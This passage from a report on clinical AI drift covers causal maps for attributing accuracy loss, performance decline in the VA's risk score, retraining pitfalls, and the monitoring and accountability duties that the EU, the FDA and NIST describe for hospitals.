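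Because the rule for each case was chosen at random, the difference is unlikely to come from harder cases or better reviewers. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 3.9 points, so even 2,000 cases are only just enough to show that the order matters. If the same people review both groups, habits from one may carry over to the other and make the rules look more alike.

The experiment shows what the rule does now, but not whether it caused last year's decline. Reviewers may have been seeing the model's answer first all along. The hospital should test only rules it would be willing to use on any patient.

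### Causal system maps

When a system has many parts, staff may not know where to start testing. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) proposes that organisations draw a map of causes and effects. Its example is a company that uses one model to predict which customers will leave and another to choose promotions for them. Software turns logs of customer activity into the first model's inputs, and business rules determine which at-risk customers the company contacts.

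Suppose the second model's choices suddenly change. The map has three levels, each of which answers one question:

- The top level shows only the final output of each subsystem, so the company can find which team's part changed first. If the retention team has changed its rules for contacting people, the second model is now receiving different customers.
- The middle level shows the steps inside that subsystem, along with conditions such as the software version and how fresh the data is. A failed job that left old activity counts in place would show up here.
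- The bottom level covers the outside world. A service outage, for example, may have made customers less active even though the records are accurate.

A statistical method can then divide the change among its causes. Each variable on the map has a mechanism, the rule that generates it. If nothing on the map causes a variable, its mechanism is its distribution, such as *P(age)*. Otherwise, its mechanism is its conditional distribution given its causes, such as *P(activity | age)*. The software estimates every mechanism for the old and new periods, then replaces old mechanisms with new ones in different combinations.

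In an invented case, the first model used to be correct for 80% of young customers and 90% of older ones. The share of young customers has risen from 40% to 60%. At the same time, a fault has started to drop some activity records, which lowers accuracy to 60% for young customers and 80% for older ones.

| Mix of customers | Activity records | Predictions that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 86% |
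| New | Old | 84% |
| Old | New | 72% |
| New | New | 68% |

Accuracy has fallen by 18 points. The new mix lowers it by 2 points if the records are still good and by 4 if they are already faulty, an average of 3. The faulty records lower it by 14 points under the old mix and by 16 under the new one, an average of 15. The two averages add up to 18. Each is a Shapley value, a cause's average contribution over all the orders in which the changes could have happened.

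This calculation needs outcome labels, enough data to estimate each mechanism, both young and older customers in each period, and a correct map. If a new product both attracted young people and changed how everyone used the service, and the map omits the product, the method will attribute its effects to the wrong causes. Leest and colleagues accept that some investigations will end without an answer and that the scores may be spread over several variables. Their paper proposes the method and a research agenda but does not test the method in a working company. A hospital would also have to include its operators' habits in the map, and few hospitals measure them.

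### The Veterans model

A study of a US government model shows how hard it is to separate causes using records alone. The Veterans Health Administration (VA) uses the Care Assessment Needs score to estimate which of its primary care patients will be hospitalised or die within 90 days. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) examined 27.8 million yearly scores for 7.2 million veterans. The score is a percentile, and the study counted the top 10% of patients as high risk.

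| Scored in December of | Patients who had the outcome | Correct flags | Patients with the outcome who were flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.8% | 18.3% | 48% |
| 2017 | 3.9% | 18.7% | 48% |
| 2018 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 47% |
| 2019 | 3.1% | 15.7% | 50% |
| 2020 | 3.0% | 14.3% | 48% |

The researchers could rule out a new model version, because they recalculated every score with the original coefficients. But they used data from the VA's data warehouse, which may include results that arrived too late for the live system. The study therefore can't show whether late inputs made the live scores worse.

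The fall in correct flags comes almost entirely from the drop in outcomes. The share of flags that are correct is

*share of outcomes flagged · prevalence / share of patients flagged*

If the model had still flagged 48.4% of the outcomes in 2020, as it did in 2016, the share of correct flags would have been 0.484 · 2.97% / 10%, or 14.4%. The actual figure was 14.3%. The score's ability to find these patients had hardly changed, but fewer patients had the outcome while the number of flags stayed fixed.

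Nineteen inputs also shifted, including those for telephone consultations, office visits, hospital admissions, blood tests and vital signs. When Kolla and colleagues trained versions of the model without the shifted and most influential inputs, the drift was no smaller. This doesn't prove that the shifts were harmless, because any version that flags 10% of patients will have fewer correct flags when outcomes become rarer.

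The reason outcomes became rarer is less clear. The study found little drift from 2016 to 2018 and more from 2019 to 2020, and links the decline to the COVID-19 pandemic. But the largest yearly drop in correct flags, from 18.4% to 15.7%, came between the scores of December 2018 and December 2019, a change that neither period covers. The 90 days after the December 2019 scores ran only until March 2020, when the pandemic had just begun to disrupt American hospitals. Something else probably contributed, perhaps a change in who was admitted or in how the VA recorded hospital stays.

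Successful treatment of flagged patients is unlikely to be the main cause. It would have reduced outcomes mostly among those patients, but between the 2018 and 2019 scores, outcomes fell by about 15% among flagged patients and 24% among the rest.

The study did not test for concept drift and so can't rule it out. It also can't separate the shifted inputs from one another, because fewer visits mean fewer blood tests. Comparing VA hospitals that expanded telehealth at different times might help.

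The decline also affected a measure of care quality that the VA tracks, the share of high-risk veterans who receive palliative care. That share looked stable, at 2.9% in 2018 and 2.8% in 2020, but among the high-risk veterans who received such care, the proportion who were neither hospitalised nor died within the 90 days rose from 61% to 69%.

### Matching the response to the cause

Sebin and Karaman Sebin recommend that hospitals decide in advance which signs require action and who is accountable for it. Applied to the causes in earlier sections, this gives a list like the following:

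| Finding | Response | Who can usually act |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs arrive late, blank or with a new meaning | Repair the feed and score the affected cases again | Data team and the department that produces the data |
| Routing has changed the mix of cases | Restore the rule, or set a threshold that suits the new mix | The service that uses the model |
| Escalations exceed capacity | Add reviewers or narrow the model's use | Operations managers |
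| Operators check less or enter less | Train them again, redesign the screen or cut needless alerts | The manager responsible for the workflow |
| Inputs are sound, but predicted risks are too high or too low | Recalibrate | The model's owner |
| A new version or setting caused the change | Roll back | The supplier or the model's owner |
| Harm is serious and the cause is unknown | Restrict or stop the system | The safety team |

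The hospital may have to act on the last row first, because an investigation can take weeks. But stopping the system leaves staff to manage without it, and they may be out of practice.

Many organisations haven't decided when they would stop using an AI system. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* developed a checklist for Britain's National Health Service, in part by applying it retrospectively to two AI deployments. Procurement and information governance were relatively complete at launch, but plans for monitoring and stopping the systems were less complete. Staff also lacked a clear route for escalating a disagreement between a clinician and the AI system. Two deployments are too few to show how common these gaps are.

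Recalibration takes little work, but it only helps if the organisation uses the predicted probabilities. Kolla and colleagues suggest recalibration for small, frequent shifts and retraining for large, lasting ones, but note that recalibration may not suit the VA's score. The usual methods keep patients in the same order, so the same 10% would still be flagged. The VA would have to flag fewer people to avoid more false alarms when outcomes become rarer, for example by using a fixed level of risk instead of a percentile.

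### How retraining can make a workflow fault permanent

Retraining is tempting because it can raise accuracy whatever caused the decline. Suppose the sepsis model detected 85% of cases before the laboratory moved, and detects 60% now that lactate results arrive late. The hospital could retrain it in two ways.

Ordinary patient records contain the late lactate results, so a new model trained on them learns to rely on lactate. Lactate is still missing when the live system runs, so detection hardly improves. Davis and colleagues warn that models can perform differently when they move from historical data to live use, partly because the timing of the data changes.

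If developers train on the inputs as the live system received them, the new model learns to make predictions without relying on lactate. Detection rises to, say, 72%. The alarm stops, and the hospital closes the investigation. But repairing the feed would have brought the original model back to 85%. If the laboratory later speeds up, the new model gains little because it gives lactate almost no weight.

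Kolla and colleagues list removing inputs that have lost their predictive value as one possible response to drift. That makes sense if a test has become obsolete, but not if it is still useful and only arrives late. The same caution applies when operators change what they record. If nurses have stopped recording a symptom, a retrained model will learn to ignore it, and nurses will then have even less reason to record it.

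A hospital should therefore check the data feed before it retrains, test the new model on both repaired and unrepaired inputs, and have a rule for accepting the new version. Newsbeast's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στα νοσοκομεία*, a Greek news report, describes AEGIS, a framework that researchers at Sweden's Karolinska Institute published in October 2026. AEGIS uses preset rules to approve a retrained version, approve it with conditions, refer it for clinical review or reject it. A separate alarm warns when the version in use may need attention. Such rules can stop a worse model from replacing a better one, but in the example the retrained model is better than the current one, so a comparison on current data would approve it.

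### Who monitors deployed systems

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has asked practitioners what makes monitoring difficult. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, published as NIST AI 800-4, draw on three workshops in April and May 2025 with more than 250 participants, and on 87 papers. They sort monitoring into six categories:

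| Category | What it asks |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? |
| Operations | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? |
| Human factors | How do people and the system interact, and are the outputs clear and good? |
| Security | Is the system safe from attack and misuse? |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and rules? |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it benefit people more widely? |

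Most causes of drift in a frozen model involve the first three categories at once. For example, a late laboratory result is an operational problem that appears as a loss of functionality, and how staff respond to it is a human factors issue.

The NIST report lists insufficient research on feedback loops between people and AI systems as a gap. One workshop participant asked how to document the ways using these systems changes users' behaviour. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature excerpts, which suggests that practitioners worry about them more than researchers study them. The evidence is limited because the researchers started with papers chosen by in-house experts and found others through citations, so they may have missed relevant work in fields such as aviation or human–computer interaction.

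Participants also asked who should monitor a system and who should fix what monitoring finds. Rao and colleagues list both as open questions.

*Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) uses the term "accountability vacuum" for unclear or unenforced responsibilities in medicine. A hospital can have such a vacuum despite having a legal duty, a professional code and a governance committee, if nobody is responsible for monitoring the override rate.

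*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review of 22 studies, reports that 47.4% of hospitals do not assess the accuracy of their AI tools and 51.4% have no procedure for assessing bias. Lack of funding is one reason. *From Algorithm to Bedside* describes monitoring and recalibration after launch as rarely funded and even more rarely required.

In November 2026, *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) reported that a review of 12 studies of clinical AI found none that described a formal mechanism for clinicians to continue oversight after launch. This claim is best treated as unverified, because the article doesn't name the review or its authors, and readers can't check how the reviewers chose the studies or what they counted as formal. The headline also overstates the finding, since a study may leave out oversight that took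 place. Penda Health, for example, tracked its clinicians' unresolved alerts and coached them while its tool was in use.

### Duties in the European Union

The EU AI Act sets duties for high-risk AI, a category that includes many medical systems. It distinguishes the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard its output and stop it.

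Under Article 26, as Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026) summarises it, deployers must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the right competence, training and authority, monitor the system, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If they identify a serious incident, they must immediately inform the provider and the authorities. Deployers that control the input data must ensure it is relevant and representative enough for the system's purpose.

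Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime, including data that deployers supply.

These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment has postponed the rules for high-risk AI to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products with their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

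### The US approach

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates manufacturers more than it regulates how hospitals use their products. *From scanner to scalpel* describes the FDA's predetermined change control plans, which let a manufacturer specify in advance certain modifications and the methods for developing, testing and introducing them. For example, a manufacturer could plan to retrain a model on images from new scanners.

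These plans cover changes to the device itself, not changes in the patients or data it is used on. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* says the FDA's frameworks put more emphasis on monitoring after launch. In September 2025 the agency asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI-enabled devices in real use, but that request doesn't oblige anyone to act.

Most devices also have little evidence of patient benefit to compare later results with. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, found that only 34 of the 1,357 cleared devices were linked to registered prospective trials, and only three had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths, illness or readmissions.

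Some hospital models are outside the FDA's review. Cognizant cites a sepsis model from Epic, a maker of patient record software. In an external study, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis. Hospitals used it as decision support without FDA clearance, so only their own governance applied.

### When only the workflow changes

Suppose the hospital moves its laboratory and nobody touches the model. Under the EU rules, the hospital would probably not have to notify anyone of the move. But it must monitor the system even when the model hasn't changed, so it should notice that alerts have fallen. If it has reason to think the system has become a risk, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. Late lactate results could also breach the rule on input data. If the hospital started to use the model for a different purpose, it could take on some of the provider's duties.

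Under the US rules, the move would not count as a modification by the manufacturer, so it would not trigger a new FDA review. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a medical device may have caused, but someone first has to connect the harm to the device. A patient whose sepsis alert never came may look like any other patient whose illness was recognised late.

Incident reports are a poor way to detect drift. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an analysis of 266 reports about devices that use machine learning, of which 16% described actual harm and 4% near misses. Such reports don't show how often people used the devices, so no one can calculate an incident rate, and they rarely separate the model's part from the workflow's.

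Professional guidance goes further than the law. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* says that a redesigned workflow or an altered input feed should trigger a reassessment in proportion to the change. The American Medical Association published a non-binding framework for clinical AI agents in October 2026. Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* says the framework assigns accountability by each participant's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm.

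### Who has the data

By that standard, responsibility for the late laboratory results is divided, because control and knowledge are in different places:

| Who | What they know | What they probably don't know |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | When it moved and how long each test takes | That a model needs the result within an hour |
| Hospital's data team | Which inputs were missing at each prediction | Why they were missing |
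| Clinicians | Which patients seemed ill without an alert | Whether other wards see the same pattern |
| Supplier | Which model version is running | What changed in the hospital |
| Regulator | Which incidents people reported | Gradual changes that nobody reported |

The NIST report describes similar gaps for general-purpose models. A developer may not know how people use its model unless the deployer collects and shares that information. Activity logs may contain personal data that a deployer can't legally pass on without consent, and companies may withhold unfavourable information. Some employees use AI tools through personal accounts, which their employer can't monitor.

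The EU's six-month minimum for keeping logs is shorter than the 18 to 24 months over which Kopanitsa's four systems drifted. A hospital that deletes its logs after six months can't replay last year's inputs, and the required logs may not contain the full inputs even before then. Longer storage costs money and increases the risk to patients' privacy. A compromise is to keep a small random sample of complete cases from each month, with strict limits on access.

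The laboratory can't be expected to know which models depend on it. If the hospital keeps a list of each model's inputs and their sources, its data team can tell departments which changes to announce in advance. The team can then replay a few hundred recent cases with the expected delay before the laboratory moves.
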